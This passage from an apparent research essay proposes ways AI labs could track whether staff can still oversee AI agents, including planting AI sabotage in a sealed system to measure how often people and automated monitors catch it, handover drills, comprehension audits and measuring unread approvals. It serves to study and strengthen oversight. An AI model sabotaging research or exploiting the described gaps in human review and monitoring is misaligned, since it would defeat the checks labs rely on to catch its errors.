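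The later pauses are more evidence that labs can restore stricter checks, which a deep competency trap would prevent. OpenAI stopped important work a second time, and Anthropic delayed its next model as a precaution. The embedded evaluators also begin to rebuild oversight's independence, though on a small scale.

The labs responded with restrictions, monitors, waiting periods and outside experts, but none of these required their own staff to become better at reading an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment to outside evaluators includes testing whether staff understand what they are building. A lab might therefore be able to stop its agents but have too few people who can tell whether it is safe to restart them.

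### Signs a lab could track

An AI can also plant the errors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose telling an AI to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the lab's systems and counting how often the usual oversight catches it. To look for a competency trap, the lab should measure the catch rate for people alone, the automated monitor alone, and both together. If people's rate falls while the combined rate stays high, the monitor is catching what people miss, and the combined rate alone would not show their decline.

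The test needs more planted errors than a lab might expect. With 20 errors, a reviewer who usually catches 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% by luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 60%, the lab would need to plant about 80 errors before the fall and another 80 after it.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how many AI-produced results prove defective at each level of human review. This measure uses real errors, but staff probably review the riskiest work most closely, which would make careful review look less effective than it is. A lab could avoid this bias by choosing at random which changes get closer review.

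Another useful sign is how long a person needs to take over a task from an agent. Every few months, a lab could switch off the agents on one project, ask a researcher to find a known fault or finish an experiment, and compare the time taken with that of earlier attempts. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a team should be able to recover its understanding of an important system within two months of an expert leaving. If agents wrote most of the system, there may never have been such an expert, so the first drill could take longer than expected.

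Their main proposal, a comprehension audit, tests understanding directly. Outside experts choose a recent piece of research and spend about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain how it works and why the team chose it. If the staff fail, the lab pauses any release that depends on the work until they understand it.

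A small number of random audits would probably reveal a widespread lack of understanding among a lab's staff. If staff don't understand a quarter of the lab's projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they don't understand a tenth, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of about that size would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup. No lab has tried one, and auditors would need experience to agree on what counts as understanding.

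The share of approved changes that no person read is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues recommend keeping lists of what agents may do without permission. These lists would cover changes that nobody was supposed to review, but not those that someone approved without reading. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without commenting, and it is unclear how much of those changes they read. A lab could find out by recording whether the reviewer opened the change and how long it stayed on the screen.
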